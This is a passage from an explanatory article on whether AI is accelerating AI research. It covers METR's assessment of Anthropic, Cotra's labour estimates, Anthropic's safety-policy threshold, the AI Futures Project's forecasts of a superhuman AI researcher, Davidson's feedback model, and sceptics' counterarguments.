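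Readers cannot check these judgements because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. White (2026) broadly accepted METR's conclusions on the company's behalf in a letter to a British parliamentary committee, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and conceded that the redactions make those conclusions hard for others to verify.

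The 80% figure is therefore the expert opinion of people who saw the data. METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, which makes the opinion more credible, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

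### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Better models come from improved algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each contributes two doublings in a normal year, for a total of four. At twice that pace, the total would be eight. If computing power still contributed two, algorithms would have to contribute six, three times as many as before. If algorithms had originally contributed two-thirds of the progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

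She then assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. To improve algorithms two to three times as fast with the same growth in computing power, a company would need four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²).

Finally, faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. She estimates that after several months at that pace, it would need about ten times as much labour, although the figure could be substantially higher or lower. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of working time for each calendar day, which is much more useful than hiring ten times as many people.

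Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their output by about twelve. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Measuring output is not much more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but the usefulness of a program does not grow in proportion to its length.

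Cotra's calculation also depends on giving labour and computing power equal weight. If labour mattered more, a smaller increase in labour would explain the same progress. For example, if effort were proportional to labour^0.75, improving algorithms three times as fast would take 3^(1/0.75), or about 4.3, times as much labour instead of nine times.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. The company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the fastest pace it sustained without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

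*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed. In August, Anthropic reported a less than twofold acceleration. On 2 November, it told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in another amendment to its stock-market listing documents, it said that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

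A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. That statement concerned a single model, so it is compatible with the company's statement about its expected pace. The policy has a separate test for a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, and the company said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to passing it.

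Outsiders disagree about whether the company had already observed the doubling. Cotra thinks it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

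Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate, since rapid progress attracts investors, but it can also be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The filing is good evidence of what the company believes, but readers cannot judge from it whether the belief is right.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

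The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its model treats AI progress as a loop:

1. People and AI systems write the code for experiments, and the available computing power limits how many experiments they can run.
2. The researchers' "taste", or skill at choosing experiments, determines how much they learn from each one.
3. The results make AI software more efficient, though each further gain is harder to find.
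4. Better software and more training computing power produce more capable AI, which writes more of the code and develops better taste.

The team runs the model many times with different assumptions about each step to get a range of dates. The main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

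The group's dates have moved in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, describes a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The group meant it as a plausible story, and Kokotajlo's median was 2028. In December 2025 the group introduced its current model, which forecast the full automation of programming several years later than the earlier model, mainly because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Press reports that the group had moved superintelligence to 2034 followed this revision and are out of date, because the group moved its dates earlier again in April 2026. By August Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

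METR's assessment then surprised them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress at 1.7 times its historical rate. (Adding 80% of the extra pace to the original pace would give 1.8.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

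On 10 November all the forecasters in the group said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development much. The answers LEAP's experts gave in the spring imply only about a 20% chance of a similar milestone by 2039.

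Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
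| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

These results agree well, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and some of that data comes from staff describing their own productivity. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, nearly all the methods will be wrong.

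The February 2027 date deserves particular caution because the team kept only the very few runs of the model that had predicted the observed speed-up. In those runs, AI was already unusually good at research, so they predict an early date. If the other runs missed the speed-up because the model's structure is wrong, selecting runs does not fix the problem. When the team also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

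Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after failing to take earlier statements from Anthropic and OpenAI seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

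### Whether progress will keep accelerating

METR measured a change in pace, not the value of r. A new tool that permanently doubled every researcher's useful output could produce much the same data, but the pace would then stay at twice its old level. For this reason, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once AI automates AI research, though he considers it strong evidence that this automation will happen soon.

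Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The simple model with fixed chips assumed that doubling software quality doubles labour, and that doubling labour doubles effort. More generally, each stage has a strength, the number of doublings it produces for each doubling that goes into it. Progress accelerates if the product of the three strengths exceeds 1. With strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the product is 1.125, and each doubling of software quality takes about 94% as long as the last.

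He thinks METR's evidence shows that improvements in AI add much more labour than he had believed. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of points on the ECI, and this apparently provided far more extra labour than he would have expected.

His view of how labour translates into effort changed only slightly. Progress roughly doubled even though training computing power grew no faster than before, which is good evidence against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps without extra chips. But it does not test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds plausible, that a shortage of computing power would stop the speed-up only at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large models, in which case researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was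 not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

Davidson sees the link from research effort to better AI as a little stronger, because some of the progress in late 2025 seems to have come from research becoming easier. He notes that sceptics who doubt that AI supplied much extra labour still have to explain why progress sped up. Unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster, the remaining explanation is that each unit of research achieved more.

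Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable" and that the evidence does not yet settle whether one will happen. He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating. A company that permanently moved at five times its old pace would make ten years' worth of progress in two years.

### Sceptics

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam does not expect an explosion soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to the product of Davidson's three strengths, that product is now between 0.1 and 0.2. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, that large gains in benchmark scores bring much smaller practical gains, and that companies need exponentially more resources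 to keep improving their models at the same rate. If so, better AI might be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, and argued in part that nobody could see progress accelerating. METR's data weakens that argument considerably but leaves his others largely unaffected, since the report covers well-specified tasks and METR is uncertain how closely they relate to broader real-world abilities. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

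Other sceptics accept that AI may improve quickly but expect its effects to spread slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and institutions take decades to adapt to general-purpose technologies. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and working methods around it. Hospitals, courts and banks face similar delays, and safety rules also limit how quickly they can hand decisions to a machine.

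This is a strong argument against expecting AI to transform the whole economy within a year or two of a breakthrough. It is weaker against the feedback inside AI companies, which can start using a new model the day they finish training it. Slow adoption could still hold these companies back indirectly, because they need money from customers, or from investors who expect customers to spend more later, to pay for the chips their experiments run on.
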